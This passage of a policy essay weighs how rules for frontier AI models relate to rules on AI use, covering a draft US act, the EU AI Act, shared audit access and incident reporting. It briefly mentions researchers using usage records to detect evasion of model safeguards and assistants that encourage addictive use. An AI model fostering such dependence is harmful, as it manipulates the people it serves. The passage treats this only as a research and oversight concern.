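Frontier rules could still displace rules on use if Congress traded one for the other. The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would create national rules for frontier models and override certain state laws on AI development for three years. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) predicts that the draft would leave most existing state laws in place. California's rule on dismissals would probably survive because it governs employers,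 not developers. But if a later version also overrode state laws on hiring and chatbots, states would lose those protections in exchange for a federal frontier law.

The EU's AI Act contains rules for both large models and high-risk uses. The EU later postponed the rules for high-risk uses but left the obligations on large models in place, and its code of practice for those models does not require companies to assess job losses or dependence on AI. This is the best legislative evidence for the critics, but to make their case they would have to show that lawmakers would have kept the original dates for high-risk uses if the Act had not covered large models.

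### Tools that serve both

Some work on catastrophic and structural risks needs the same information. Strauss and colleagues propose that AI companies give approved researchers and auditors secure access to records of how their systems behave in use. Researchers could use these records to look for bias, early signs that someone has found a dangerous way around a model's safeguards, or assistants that encourage addictive use. A company would have to build the secure connection only once.

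States have begun to reuse frontier reports as well. Virginia's AI task force will ask companies for the confidential reports they give New York under the RAISE Act, according to Blank Rome. Virginia wants the reports so that it can prepare for cyberattacks. A labor department could make a similar request but would probably learn little about jobs, because the New York law is about catastrophic risk.

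Incident reports could be more useful. If an AI service failed and a hospital could not schedule surgery for two days, but nobody died, a law on catastrophes might not require a report. If regulators also asked for reports of long outages, including which organizations lost service and how long they took to recover, they could use the system they had built for catastrophes to learn about reliance on AI. One of the British grants pays for research on how to investigate and learn from such incidents.

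Funders who care only about extinction may also have reason to support structural work. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can make existential risks worse. For example, a public that has lost its shared sources of facts might respond badly to a warning about a dangerous model.

Specialized staff are harder to share than data. A biologist who tests whether models can help someone make a pathogen can't also estimate how many payroll clerks employers have stopped hiring. If an agency has money for only one more person, hiring a biologist crowds out a labor economist. Legislators can avoid that choice by funding research on jobs separately, as Representative Casar's token-tax bill would.
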